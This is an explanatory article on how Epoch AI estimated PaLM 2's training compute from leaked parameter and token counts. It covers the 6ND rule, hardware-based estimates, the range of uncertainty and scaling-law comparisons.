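# How Much Computation Trained Google's PaLM 2: Epoch AI's Estimate of 7×10^24 FLOP

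## What Google disclosed about PaLM 2 and what was leaked

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, estimates that Google used about 7.3×10^24 floating point operations to train PaLM 2, a language model it announced in May 2023. Google did not publish the total or the figures needed to calculate it. Epoch based its estimate on two numbers that the business news channel CNBC reported from internal Google documents: 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion training tokens.

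A floating point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Training compute is a count, not a speed, so it is the same whether a company does the arithmetic in a month or a year. Epoch AI estimates that PaLM 2's training compute was roughly seven trillion trillion FLOP.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the PaLM 2 entry of its table *Compute-intensive models*, Epoch converts 3.6 trillion tokens into about 2.7 trillion words, or three quarters of a word per token. In the simplest kind of training, the model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to improve its predictions. An ordinary model requires some arithmetic for every parameter each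 time it processes a token, so the two leaked numbers are enough to estimate the training computation.

### What Google announced

Google presented PaLM 2, the successor to its April 2022 Pathways Language Model (PaLM), on 10 May 2023 at I/O, its annual developer conference. The launch post, *Introducing PaLM 2* (Ghahramani, 2023), listed four sizes, which were, from smallest to largest, Gecko, Otter, Bison and Unicorn. Gecko could run on a phone without an internet connection. Google also announced more than 25 products and features that used the model, including Bard, then its chatbot, and writing help in Gmail and Google Docs. There were also specialised versions for medicine, trained by Google's health researchers, and for cybersecurity. Ghahramani said more versions would follow as Google put the model into products. The name "PaLM 2" therefore covers several trained models, which makes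 a single leaked parameter count hard to interpret.

Google's launch post gives no figure for parameters, tokens or compute. TechCrunch noted on launch day that the only technical details Google had offered were that it built the model with JAX, its numerical computing library, and on TPU v4 chips, which it designs for machine learning. Zoubin Ghahramani, the Google DeepMind vice president who wrote the post, told reporters at a briefing that parameter count was "not really a useful way of thinking about" what models can do. He may well have been right about capabilities, but the parameter count is one of the two numbers needed to estimate training compute, along with the number of training tokens.

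The "PaLM 2 Technical Report", released with the model, gave somewhat more detail, but mostly by comparison with PaLM. It says that the largest model, PaLM 2-L, is "significantly smaller" than the largest PaLM "but uses more training compute" (quoted in Willison, 2023). It also describes the training corpus as "significantly larger" than PaLM's, in a sentence that Epoch copied into its table.

Google called this change of proportions "compute-optimal scaling". With a fixed amount of training compute, a developer can train a large model on less text or a smaller model on more, and the compute-optimal split is the one that gives the best model. Google's *PaLM 2* page describes this as growing the model and its training data in proportion to each other, and credits it with making PaLM 2 smaller, faster and cheaper to run than its predecessor. According to Synced's *Google’s PaLM 2 Technical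 Report Details the New Model Family’s Research Advances* (2023), the researchers recommended a ratio of roughly one to one, whereas developers had commonly grown models up to three times faster than data sets.

Google did not publish the exact figures for PaLM 2. Epoch's table includes Google's wording, which says that details of model size and architecture were "withheld from external publication" and lists compute requirements as "Not reported." Google had disclosed much more about PaLM thirteen months earlier, including its parameter count, token count and number of chips. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists the largest PaLM at 2.5×10^24 FLOP, about eight times the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-3.

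| | PaLM, as published | PaLM 2, as Google described it | PaLM 2, as CNBC reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 540 billion | "significantly smaller" (largest model) | 340 billion |
| Training tokens | 780 billion | "significantly larger" body of text | 3.6 trillion |
| Training compute | 2.5×10^24 FLOP | more than PaLM (largest model) | – |
| Chips | 6,144 TPU v4 | TPU v4, number withheld | – |

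Google's secrecy was in line with industry practice. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size, hardware or training compute. CNBC reported that both companies cited competition as their reason.

### The CNBC report

On 16 May 2023, six days after the launch, CNBC reported, based on internal documents it had seen, that Google trained PaLM 2 on 3.6 trillion tokens, compared with 780 billion for PaLM. According to the same documents, PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters, compared with 540 billion for PaLM.

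CNBC did not specify which of the four PaLM 2 sizes its numbers describe. They probably describe the largest, since the article compared 340 billion parameters with the 540 billion of the largest PaLM. Google's own statements strongly support this reading of the parameter count. If the second-largest model had 340 billion parameters, the largest would need more than that while still being "significantly smaller" than 540 billion, which would be odd spacing for a family whose smallest member fits on a phone. The token count is less certain, because Google may not have trained every size on the same amount of text.

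CNBC's earlier reporting on PaLM 2 gives some reason to trust the leaked documents. On 8 May, two days before the launch, BGR (2023) relayed a CNBC story about internal documents for the conference keynote. CNBC reported that Google would announce a model named PaLM 2, which covered more than 100 languages and had taken coding, mathematics and creative writing tests. The Decoder's *Google to unveil new language model and Bard image AI* (2023) carried the same account, including the internal codename "Unified Language Model". Google's announcement then confirmed the name and the 100 languages. So CNBC's journalists did have genuine Google documents that month, and it's reasonable to give their second story more credit than an anonymous rumour.

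That track record offers only limited support for the numbers, however. The first story described things Google was about to announce, so readers could check it against the launch within two days. Google had no plan to announce the parameter and token counts, and no similar check followed. CNBC also never published the documents, so outsiders can't tell when they were written or whether the figures describe a finished training run or a planned one.

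The leaked figures for PaLM 2 are consistent with all of Google's public statements. The leaked parameter count is 63% of PaLM's, and the leaked token count is about 4.6 times PaLM's. The product of parameters and tokens is therefore nearly three times as large as PaLM's, which agrees with Google's remark that the new model took more training compute. The ratio of tokens to parameters also rose, as compute-optimal scaling would suggest, from about 1.4 for PaLM to about 10.6 for PaLM 2, based on the leaked figures.

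These checks would catch a large error, such as a parameter count above PaLM's, but they can't establish the exact values. A model with 300 billion parameters and 3 trillion training tokens would fit Google's statements about as well, so the precision of Epoch's estimate comes entirely from the documents.

Google had said that PaLM 2 was a smaller model than its predecessor, and its researchers had written that the training data set was larger. The leaked token count supports the claim about the data. Computing's article *Google's new AI training data fivefold larger than predecessors* mistakenly said that the CNBC story called into question Google's claims about a smaller training data set.

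### From "reported" to "confirmed"

Within a day of CNBC's story, the leaked numbers began to look more official than they were. The Memo's *PaLM 2 release* (2023), an AI newsletter dated 11 May, was updated after the leak. It now lists 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens, each with the note "confirmed by CNBC on 17/May/2023".

The word "confirmed" is fair in the sense that CNBC's journalists had seen documents and the newsletter's author had not, but most readers will take it to mean that Google, or at least a second independent source, stood behind the numbers. It's also unclear what CNBC was supposed to have confirmed. The same author's web page, *Google Bard*, has an estimate of the model's training data that totals about 6 trillion tokens and is marked as a "best guess" not confirmed by Google. In an update directly above the estimate, the author writes that CNBC "confirms"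 a data set of 3.6 trillion tokens. If the leak is correct, the guess was too high by two thirds.

Academic papers are inconsistent about PaLM 2's parameter count. *A Reality check of the benefits of LLM in business* (June 2024) notes that Google has not publicly disclosed it. Six months later, *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* (2024) listed PaLM 2 at 340 billion parameters in the same column as PaLM's 540 billion. Google published the PaLM figure, but the PaLM 2 figure comes from a leak reported in a single news story. The table does not distinguish between the two, so a researcher who copies the PaLM 2 figure from it has no reason to suspect that it was leaked.

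Epoch's staff were more careful to show where their figures came from. In their notes on PaLM 2, they state that the parameter count "was leaked to CNBC" and attribute the token count to "leaked documents", linking to the article both times.

Google does not appear to have confirmed or corrected either number since. The company updated its launch post on 12 September 2023, but the post still has no figures. Its PaLM 2 page, which it revised to mention a newer version of the model, has none either.

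In October 2023, researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton scored ten AI companies on how much they had disclosed about their main models. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) used 100 yes-or-no questions and only public information. PaLM 2 received zero for model size, data size and compute usage. Google earned a point on one of the seven questions about compute, for disclosing who owned the hardware. It earned no point for the hardware itself, although it had named the type of chip.

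These zeros are some evidence that Google had not published the size of PaLM 2 or of its training data, because the researchers showed the companies their scores before publication and let them object. All ten companies replied, and eight contested at least some of their scores. Google could have pointed out any disclosure the researchers had missed, but the final scores stayed at zero.

This was typical of the ten companies. Only Meta and Hugging Face, which release their models for download, earned the point for model size, and none earned the point for compute usage. Bommasani and colleagues were surprised that no company had directly stated its training compute with enough precision, though they added that several had released enough information for others to calculate an estimate or an upper limit. PaLM 2's parameter and token counts came from the leak, and Epoch's table, which extends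 to models from February 2025, still credits them to CNBC.

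## Calculating training compute from parameters and tokens

Epoch got its estimate by multiplying PaLM 2's leaked parameter count by its leaked token count, and the result by 6. The 6 comes from a rule of thumb that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived while studying how language models improve with size. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens, the 6ND rule is:

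training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Researchers still use it. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calls it "the standard approximation".

### Where the 6 comes from

Most of a language model's parameters are weights. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and each layer turns that list into a new one by taking weighted sums. For each token, the model multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so it needs about two million FLOP per token. A forward pass, which runs through all the layers to predict the next token, therefore takes about 2N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters.

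The training software then measures the error in the prediction and works back through the layers, from last to first, to find how a small change in each weight would alter that error. This backward pass requires about twice as much computation as the forward pass. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, explains that at every layer the software must calculate both the effect of each weight on the error, to adjust the weights, and the effect of each input, to continue to the layer before. Each of these calculations takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, so the backward pass takes 4N FLOP per token and the two passes together take 6N.

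Adjusting the weights adds almost no computation, because the software does it once per batch of tokens and batches are large. Meta used batches of 16 million tokens for Llama 3.1 405B, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

Some publications count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the total. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the institute's methods, counts them as two, as chipmakers usually do when stating the speed of their chips.

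### Epoch's record for PaLM 2

With the figures that CNBC reported, the calculation is:

6 × (340×10^9) × (3.6×10^12) = 7.34×10^24 FLOP

Training took about 2 trillion FLOP per token over 3.6 trillion tokens. Epoch's table, *Compute-intensive models*, lists the total as 7.34×10^24 FLOP, rounded to 7.3×10^24 in the accompanying note. According to the note, Google's technical report "suggests heuristic of C=6ND", so Epoch applied a formula that Google's researchers had used. The record lists the hardware as TPU v4 without a chip count, and its confidence label is "Likely".

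The dataset column in Epoch's record gives PaLM 2's training data as 2.7 trillion words, but the 6ND rule needs tokens. Using the word count gives 5.5×10^24 FLOP, which is a quarter too low. Epoch also entered words for PaLM and Falcon-180B, which leads to the same underestimate, but it entered tokens for Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5-72B. Only the notes show which unit each entry uses.

### What the rule leaves out

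The rule counts only arithmetic that involves parameters. It leaves out other arithmetic, mainly in attention, where the model compares each token with the others in the same stretch of text. The amount of this arithmetic per token grows with the length of that stretch, called the sequence length. Kaplan and colleagues dropped it from their formula because it is small when a model's width (the length of the list of numbers representing each token) is much more than a twelfth of the sequence length.

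PaLM's width is 18,432 and its training sequences were 2,048 tokens long, so it passes that test by a factor of about 100. The exact cost is easy to work out. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022), a Google paper, gives PaLM 118 layers, each with 48 attention units of size 256, for an attention width of 12,288. According to the derivation in *CWM*, attention costs 6 × sequence length × attention width × layers per token if the software skips comparisons with later tokens, and double that if it doesn't:

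- 6 × 2,048 × 12,288 × 118 ≈ 1.8×10^10 FLOP per token, or 3.6×10^10 when doubled
- 6N for PaLM = 6 × 540×10^9 ≈ 3.2×10^12 FLOP per token

Attention therefore adds between 0.5% and 1.1%. Google has not published the corresponding dimensions for PaLM 2. In a model of PaLM's shape, attention would add only about 4% even if the sequences were four times as long.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) provides a fuller check by counting the operations in each part of six models with between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters. The totals ranged from 1% below the 6ND figure, for the largest model, to 10% above it.

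The definition of N also varies. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embedding parameters, which store a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, while the 2022 paper included them. The choice makes little difference for a large model. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, for example, has 72.7 billion parameters with embeddings and 70.0 billion without, a difference of 4%. It's unknown whether the leaked figure of 340 billion includes embeddings.

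Repeated calculations make a bigger difference. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculates them during the backward pass. The 6ND rule covers only the arithmetic that the training method requires, so it excludes this repetition. Narang and Chowdhery (2022) reported in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* that PaLM's chips ran at 57.8% of their peak speed with all operations counted. The figure without recalculation is 46.2%, so the chips did about 25% more arithmetic than the rule gives. Published estimates normally leave out this extra work, as does Epoch's figure for PaLM 2.

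The rule also covers only one training run, while developers also train smaller versions, run experiments and sometimes abandon runs. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, with a median of 2.2. They based the range on a few models from other developers and on Meta's infrastructure, so it's only a rough guide to Google. If it applies, the development of PaLM 2 took between 9×10^24 and 3×10^25 FLOP.

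### Estimating compute from hardware

Training compute can also be estimated from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilization

Peak speed is the most FLOP per second (FLOP/s) that a chip can do, and utilization is the share of that speed that the training run achieves. Chips fall short of their peak because they wait for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI puts typical utilization in large training runs at 30–50%.

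Epoch's worked example is iGPT-L, an OpenAI image model. OpenAI said training took roughly 2,500 V100-days, equivalent to 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips running for one day. A V100 has a peak speed of 125×10^12 FLOP/s in the number format Epoch assumed OpenAI used. With an assumed utilization of 30% and 86,400 seconds in a day, the total is 8.1×10^21 FLOP.

Two of those inputs are assumptions, so Epoch prefers to count operations when it has enough information. The 6ND rule doesn't require a guess about utilization, which developers often don't report. Choosing 30% instead of 50% changes a hardware-based estimate by a factor of 1.7.

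The hardware method can't be completed for PaLM 2 because Google has not said how many chips it used or for how long, and the leaked figures don't supply either number. Google did say it used TPU v4 chips, which each have a peak speed of 275×10^12 FLOP/s. Utilization would be fairly easy to guess, since Google's *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4* reports 44–56% for a range of language models.

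### Comparing the two methods on other models

Developers have disclosed more about some other models, so the two methods can be compared on them. The table's figures come from Epoch's records, except for PaLM's hardware total, which is calculated from inputs listed there.

| Model | 6ND rule (FLOP) | Hardware method (FLOP) | Utilization used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3×10^24 | 9.8×10^24 | 43%, inferred from a larger model |
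| PaLM | 2.5×10^24 | 3.8×10^24 | 46.2%, reported |
| Amazon Titan | 4.8×10^24 | 5.3×10^24 | 30%, assumed |

Llama 3.1 405B is not in the table because Meta stated its training compute directly, as 3.8×10^25 FLOP. The rule gives 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens = 3.79×10^25, which rounds to the same number. Meta's researchers probably used the rule too, because most of the training was on sequences of 8,192 tokens, at which attention would add at least 4% and bring the total to 3.9×10^25 or more. The match shows that Meta and Epoch calculate compute the same way, which is useful for comparing models, but it isn't an independent measurement.

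For Llama 3 70B, the hardware estimate is 56% higher than the 6ND estimate. Meta reported 6.4 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, and Epoch assumed 43% utilization because the 405-billion-parameter model had achieved about that. Epoch's table lists the geometric mean of the two estimates, 7.9×10^24 FLOP. The estimates would agree if utilization averaged about 28% over all the reported hours.

PaLM's hardware figure is too high by almost the same proportion, and here we have enough information to see why. Google's PaLM paper, quoted by AI compute researcher Lennart Heim, reports that training used 6,144 chips for 1,200 hours and 3,072 chips for another 336 hours, "including some downtime and repeated steps". That comes to 8.4 million chip-hours. Multiplying by 3,600 seconds, 275×10^12 FLOP/s and 46.2% gives 3.8×10^24 FLOP, about 1.5 times the 6ND figure.

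The mistake is to apply 46.2% to all of those hours. Google calculates this kind of utilization from observed throughput, the number of tokens a system processes per second. PaLM processed 238,300 tokens per second, according to *PaLM* (2023), a blog summary of Google's paper. At that speed, 6,144 chips need about 909 hours to process PaLM's 780 billion tokens. The reported chip-hours equal 1,368 hours on the same chips, enough for 1.17 trillion tokens. The hardware method therefore overestimates PaLM's training by the equivalent of about 390 billion tokens.

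Downtime and repeated steps account for at least part of the missing third of the time, because idle chips do no arithmetic and steps that Google ran twice don't add to the 780 billion tokens. But a third is more than "some" downtime suggests, so the run may also have had slower stretches than the reported throughput implies. Either way, the 6ND figure is the better estimate of PaLM's training compute, and it agrees with the total in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*.

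The same thing may have happened with Llama 3 70B. If Meta's chip-hours also include interruptions, Epoch's averaged figure for that model is too high. Amazon Titan's two results are much closer to each other, but their agreement is weak evidence for either method because Epoch took the parameter count from a newsletter and assumed the utilization.

### How much chip time PaLM 2 would have needed

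Cottier and colleagues reversed the hardware method to estimate chip-hours for many models, dividing training compute by the speed the chips achieved. The same calculation can be used to check whether Google could have done 7.34×10^24 FLOP of training for PaLM 2 in a reasonable time.

At PaLM's 46.2% utilization with no interruptions, a TPU v4 does about 4.6×10^17 FLOP per hour, so PaLM 2 would have needed 16 million chip-hours. A more cautious estimate uses the average rate of useful training over the whole PaLM run, including downtime. That rate was about 30% of peak speed, at which PaLM 2 would have needed 24 million chip-hours. On 6,144 chips, the number Google used for PaLM, the run would have taken between 109 and 166 days.

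Google could have managed that, since it announced PaLM 2 thirteen months after PaLM and may well have used more chips than it had for PaLM. Apple later trained a model on 8,192 TPU v4 chips. Training PaLM 2 on that many would have taken 82 to 124 days.

However, many other totals would also pass this check. Twice as much compute would have taken 109 to 166 days on twice as many chips, which Google could also have done. Even ten times as much would have been possible in that time with about 61,000 chips. Epoch tentatively lists a similar number, 57,000, for Gemini Ultra, which Google announced seven months after PaLM 2.

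## How wrong the estimate could be

Epoch AI allows that PaLM 2's training compute could have been ten times higher or lower than 7.3×10^24 FLOP. Its record gives the estimate the confidence label "Likely", one of three main labels that Epoch AI defines as 90% confidence intervals. If Epoch has set the intervals well, about nine in ten contain the true value. The table shows what each label would mean for PaLM 2.

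| Label | Allowed error | Range around 7.3×10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times either way | 2.4×10^24 to 2.2×10^25 |
| Likely | 10 times either way | 7.3×10^23 to 7.3×10^25 |
| Speculative | about 31 times either way | 2.4×10^23 to 2.3×10^26 |

Epoch uses "Confident" when a developer has reported the figures, or when the estimate needs only a minor assumption, such as a utilization between 30% and 50%. It uses "Likely" when there are larger gaps in the reported information. For example, MedBERT's developers reported training their medical language model on one chip for a week but left out the number format, which could change the estimate by a factor of four. Epoch uses "Speculative" for estimates, such as the one for GPT-4, that consist almost entirely of plausible ranges for unreported inputs.

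The factor of ten comes from a label that covers three figures in each record (training compute, parameters and dataset size) and describes whichever is least certain, so it isn't an error bar for this multiplication. Epoch AI notes that the least certain figure is typically compute. The labels are also much coarser than a proper error calculation. GPT-4's label implies a factor of 31, but its entry in *Compute-intensive models* includes a 90% interval that Epoch calculated for GPT-4 alone, from 8.2×10^24 to 4.4×10^25 FLOP. That interval extends a factor of 2.6 below the estimate of 2.1×10^25 and a factor of 2.1 above it, which is narrower than the range implied by the "Confident" label.

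PaLM 2's label probably reflects where the numbers came from more than how Epoch combined them. Epoch used the same formula for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, which has the same parameter count as the one leaked for PaLM 2 and was trained on 9 trillion tokens. That estimate is labelled "Confident" because Nvidia published both numbers. Epoch also used the formula for ByteDance's Doubao-pro, but it took the parameter count from a post on a Chinese investors' website and worked out the token count from a rumoured volume of data. That estimate is labelled "Speculative". PaLM 2 falls between the two, since journalists saw company documents but nobody else has. These labels are rough judgements, and in a separate list of the largest models, Epoch calls the same Doubao-pro figure "High-precision".

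Other evidence makes both ends of the "Likely" range doubtful for PaLM 2. Google said the largest PaLM 2 used more training compute than PaLM, which rules out anything below 2.5×10^24 FLOP, or about the bottom quarter of the range on a logarithmic scale. The top of the range, 7.3×10^25 FLOP, is higher than Epoch's estimate for Gemini Ultra, Google's later and larger model.

### Possible errors in the inputs

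The 6ND rule should be accurate to within a few percent for a model like PaLM. A large error would have to come from the leaked numbers or an unusual model design.

The token count is the more doubtful of the two numbers. CNBC's *Google's newest A.I. model uses nearly five times more text data* (2023) also reported, based on the documents it had seen, that Google trained LaMDA, an earlier model for conversation, on 1.5 trillion tokens. But Google's *LaMDA* (2022) had already given the size of the dataset as 1.56 trillion words, or 2.81 trillion tokens, and CNBC's figure is close to the number of words.

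It is also far more text than LaMDA seems to have processed. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* lists LaMDA at 168 billion training tokens. Epoch AI estimates LaMDA's training compute at 3.6×10^23 FLOP, which corresponds to about 440 billion tokens for a model with 137 billion parameters. So the figure for LaMDA, which outsiders can check, looks like the size of a dataset in words rather than the number of tokens processed in training.

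This doesn't prove that the PaLM 2 figure has the same problem. Google may have trained a later version of LaMDA on more text, and the documents may have used different units for different models. Still, it's a good reason to consider other meanings of "3.6 trillion":

- **Words.** At Epoch's usual rate of three quarters of a word per token, 3.6 trillion words would be 4.8 trillion tokens, and training would have taken 9.8×10^24 FLOP. LaMDA's dataset had only 0.56 words per token. At that rate the total would be 1.3×10^25.
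- **A dataset that the model read more than once.** Training compute depends on the tokens processed, so every pass over the data counts. Two passes over 3.6 trillion tokens would have taken 1.5×10^25 FLOP.
- **A dataset that the model read only in part.** This would lower the estimate, but Google's comparison with PaLM sets a limit. A model with 340 billion parameters must process at least 1.2 trillion tokens to exceed PaLM's compute, so PaLM 2 would have read at least a third of the data.

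The parameter count could belong to the second-largest PaLM 2 model. The largest would then have had between 340 billion and 540 billion parameters, and training it on 3.6 trillion tokens would have taken less than 1.2×10^25 FLOP. The documents could also describe a plan that Google later changed. If the parameter and token counts were each up to 20% too high or too low, the training compute could be anywhere from 4.7×10^24 to 1.1×10^25 FLOP.

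The 6ND rule also assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, and Epoch counts only those. Google had built several such models before PaLM 2. One of them, GLaM, has 1.2 trillion parameters, almost nine times as many as LaMDA, but Epoch lists the same training compute for both.

If PaLM 2 were a mixture-of-experts model, it would have to use at least 34% of its parameters on each token to exceed PaLM's compute with 3.6 trillion tokens, which would be an unusually high share. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters, or 9%. The same share would put PaLM 2 at 6.9×10^23 FLOP, about a quarter of PaLM's total. Google's statement therefore makes this error unlikely, unless the model processed far more text than the leak suggests.

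Some language models have an encoder, which processes the input, and a separate decoder, which produces the output. Each token passes through only one of them, so a model whose encoder and decoder are the same size needs about half as much arithmetic per token as the rule gives. If PaLM 2 had this design, its total would be 3.7×10^24 FLOP. Google gave a slight reason to consider this when it described PaLM 2's training objectives as similar to those of UL2, a 2022 model with both an encoder and a decoder. But Google had also used those objectives to continue training PaLM, which has only a decoder, so they don't reveal PaLM 2's design.

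| Possible error | Resulting training compute (FLOP) | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 340 billion is the second-largest model | 7.3×10^24 to 1.2×10^25 | Unlikely |
| Numbers come from an earlier plan (up to 20% off) | 4.7×10^24 to 1.1×10^25 | Plausible |
| 3.6 trillion counts words | 9.8×10^24 to 1.3×10^25 | Plausible |
| Google trained on the dataset twice | 1.5×10^25 | Plausible |
| Google trained on only part of the dataset | 2.5×10^24 to 7.3×10^24 | Plausible |
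| Mixture-of-experts model | 2.5×10^24 to 7.3×10^24 | Unlikely |
| Separate encoder and decoder | 3.7×10^24 | Unlikely |

None of these errors is as likely as the plain reading of CNBC's report, in which Google trained a dense model with 340 billion parameters on 3.6 trillion tokens. If the documents are genuine and only one of the errors applies, the true figure is probably between 2.5×10^24 and 1.5×10^25 FLOP, or from about a third of Epoch's estimate to about twice it. Errors could also combine to give a higher total. If the 3.6 trillion were words, with the same ratio of tokens to words as LaMDA's data, and Google trained on the data twice, the total would be 2.6×10^25 FLOP.

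### Comparing the leak with other evidence

The leaked numbers fit Google's statements that PaLM 2 was smaller than PaLM but took more training compute. By the 6ND rule, they put PaLM 2's compute at 2.9 times PaLM's. But Willison had quoted both statements on launch day, so anyone inventing numbers six days later could have made them fit.

Google's claim of "compute-optimal scaling" is harder to reconcile with the estimate. In the best-known study of the subject, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, DeepMind researchers trained more than 400 models to find the best split between parameters and tokens. In one experiment, they trained models of different sizes with the same amount of compute and looked for the size that made the smallest prediction errors. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a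 model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model four times its size trained with the same amount of compute.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a common rule of thumb. The leaked figures for PaLM 2 give 10.6. With D = 20N, the 6ND rule becomes 120N², so the split for PaLM 2's estimated compute would be:

N = √(7.34×10^24 / 120) ≈ 247 billion parameters

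D = 20 × N ≈ 4.9 trillion tokens

Compared with this, the leaked model is 37% too large and its training data 27% too small. That looks like a substantial mismatch, but it would hardly affect the quality of the model. The DeepMind researchers fitted a formula for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other two are the errors due to limited parameters and limited data. The loss is 1.864 with the leaked figures and 1.859 with 247 billion parameters and 4.9 trillion tokens. This 0.3% difference is about how much the loss would have risen if Google had kept to Chinchilla's ratio but used 18% less compute. A developer might easily accept that for practical reasons, such as a shortage of good text.

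Google may also have found a different optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. The one-to-one scaling that Synced reported means only that the data should double when the model size does, so a developer could follow it by keeping to either 10 or 20 tokens per parameter. The best ratio can depend on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens, and PaLM 2's text was more multilingual than Chinchilla's.

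The DeepMind result is also an extrapolation at this scale. The fixed-compute experiments went up to 3×10^21 FLOP, and PaLM 2's estimated compute is more than 2,000 times that. Chinchilla itself used about a thirteenth of PaLM 2's estimated compute. The researchers acknowledged significant uncertainty about extrapolating so far, but they saw signs that they were overestimating the best size for large models. If they were, the optimum would be even further below the leaked 340 billion parameters, which would make the leak slightly less plausible. Google also advertised PaLM 2's lower serving cost, which is usually a reason to choose a smaller model and train it for longer.

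Some possible errors in the token count would remove the mismatch. If PaLM 2 was trained on two passes over 3.6 trillion tokens, it saw 21 tokens per parameter. If the 3.6 trillion figure counts words instead, LaMDA's ratio of tokens to words gives 19 tokens per parameter. Either error would mean roughly doubling the estimate of training compute. But 10.6 tokens per parameter is also a reasonable ratio, so the mismatch is only a slight reason to think that Epoch's figure is too low.

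### What PaLM 2's benchmark scores suggest

Larger training runs generally produce better scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's abilities, so PaLM 2's published scores offer another check. In 2023 an analyst fitted curves to the scores of GPT-3 and PaLM and compared PaLM 2 with the trend. He took the leaked numbers as given, but PaLM 2's unusual split between parameters and tokens made it unclear where the model belonged on a scale of compute-optimal training runs. He therefore used a lower and an upper limit:

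- A model at Chinchilla's ratio with PaLM 2's 3.6 trillion tokens would have 180 billion parameters and take 3.9×10^24 FLOP. PaLM 2 should do better than this, because it has more parameters.
- A model at that ratio with PaLM 2's 340 billion parameters would need 6.8 trillion tokens and take 1.4×10^25 FLOP. PaLM 2 should do worse than this, because it processed less text.

On average, PaLM 2 scored slightly above the trend at the lower limit and slightly below it at the upper limit. The scores are consistent with the leak, but the analyst concluded that they couldn't distinguish between the two limits, which differ by a factor of 3.6. For later comparisons he placed PaLM 2 at 7.3×10^24, the result of the 6ND rule, so his work doesn't provide a second estimate of its compute.

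Benchmark scores are imprecise evidence of training compute. Epoch sometimes estimates compute from them when a developer discloses too little for a direct calculation. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen2.5-72B, which took 7.9×10^24 FLOP, the method gave 1.5×10^25. PaLM 2's estimated compute is almost the same as Qwen's, so with an error of that size, one pass over its training data could be mistaken for two.

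### Changes in Epoch's estimates since 2025

Epoch has revised its estimates for several other large models. The 2025 copy of its table lists Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 4.6×10^26 FLOP, while the copy online in December 2026 lists it at 3.5×10^26, a quarter lower. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by about the same proportion, from 3.7×10^25 to 2.7×10^25. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 more than tripled, from 6.4×10^25 in Epoch's mid-2025 list of the largest models to 2.1×10^26.

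Epoch AI's *Changelog* covers changes to the database's documentation but not to individual estimates, so the reasons for these revisions aren't always clear. Epoch seems to have changed its view of Grok 3's hardware. The 2025 record lists 100,000 chips, while Epoch's later dataset on the size of training clusters lists 80,000, which would account for most of the reduction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's earlier figure came from benchmark scores, and such estimates can change whenever Epoch adds models or adjusts its curves.

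Both copies list PaLM 2 at 7.3×10^24 FLOP. The unchanged figure doesn't confirm the estimate, because Epoch has had no new information. The calculation uses only two numbers from one CNBC story, with no assumed utilization or fitted benchmark curve to revise. A Google spokesperson declined to comment when the story was published, and Epoch would need a disclosure from Google or another leak to improve on those numbers.

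## Where PaLM 2 stands among the largest training runs

By Epoch AI's estimates, when Google announced PaLM 2 on 10 May 2023, the only released model trained with more compute was OpenAI's GPT-4, which had come out two months earlier.

| Rank | Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 |
| 2 | PaLM 2 | Google | May 2023 | 7.3×10^24 |
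| 3 | Minerva | Google | June 2022 | 2.7×10^24 |
| 4 | GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | November 2022 | 2.6×10^24 |
| 5–7 | PaLM, U-PaLM, Flan-PaLM | Google | April–October 2022 | 2.5×10^24 each |
| 8 | FLAN 137B | Google | September 2021 | 2.0×10^24 |
| 9 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, Peng Cheng Laboratory | December 2021 | 1.0×10^24 |
| 10 | Megatron-Turing NLG 530B | Microsoft, Nvidia | October 2021 | 8.6×10^23 |

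Minerva, U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM are versions of PaLM that Google trained further. Their totals include the compute used to train PaLM, so all four entries share one large training run.

Epoch AI's *AI Models* page defines a frontier model as one in the top ten by training compute when released. PaLM 2 meets that definition even at 7.3×10^23 FLOP, the bottom of Epoch's factor-of-ten interval, where it would have ranked tenth, just ahead of DeepMind's Gopher.

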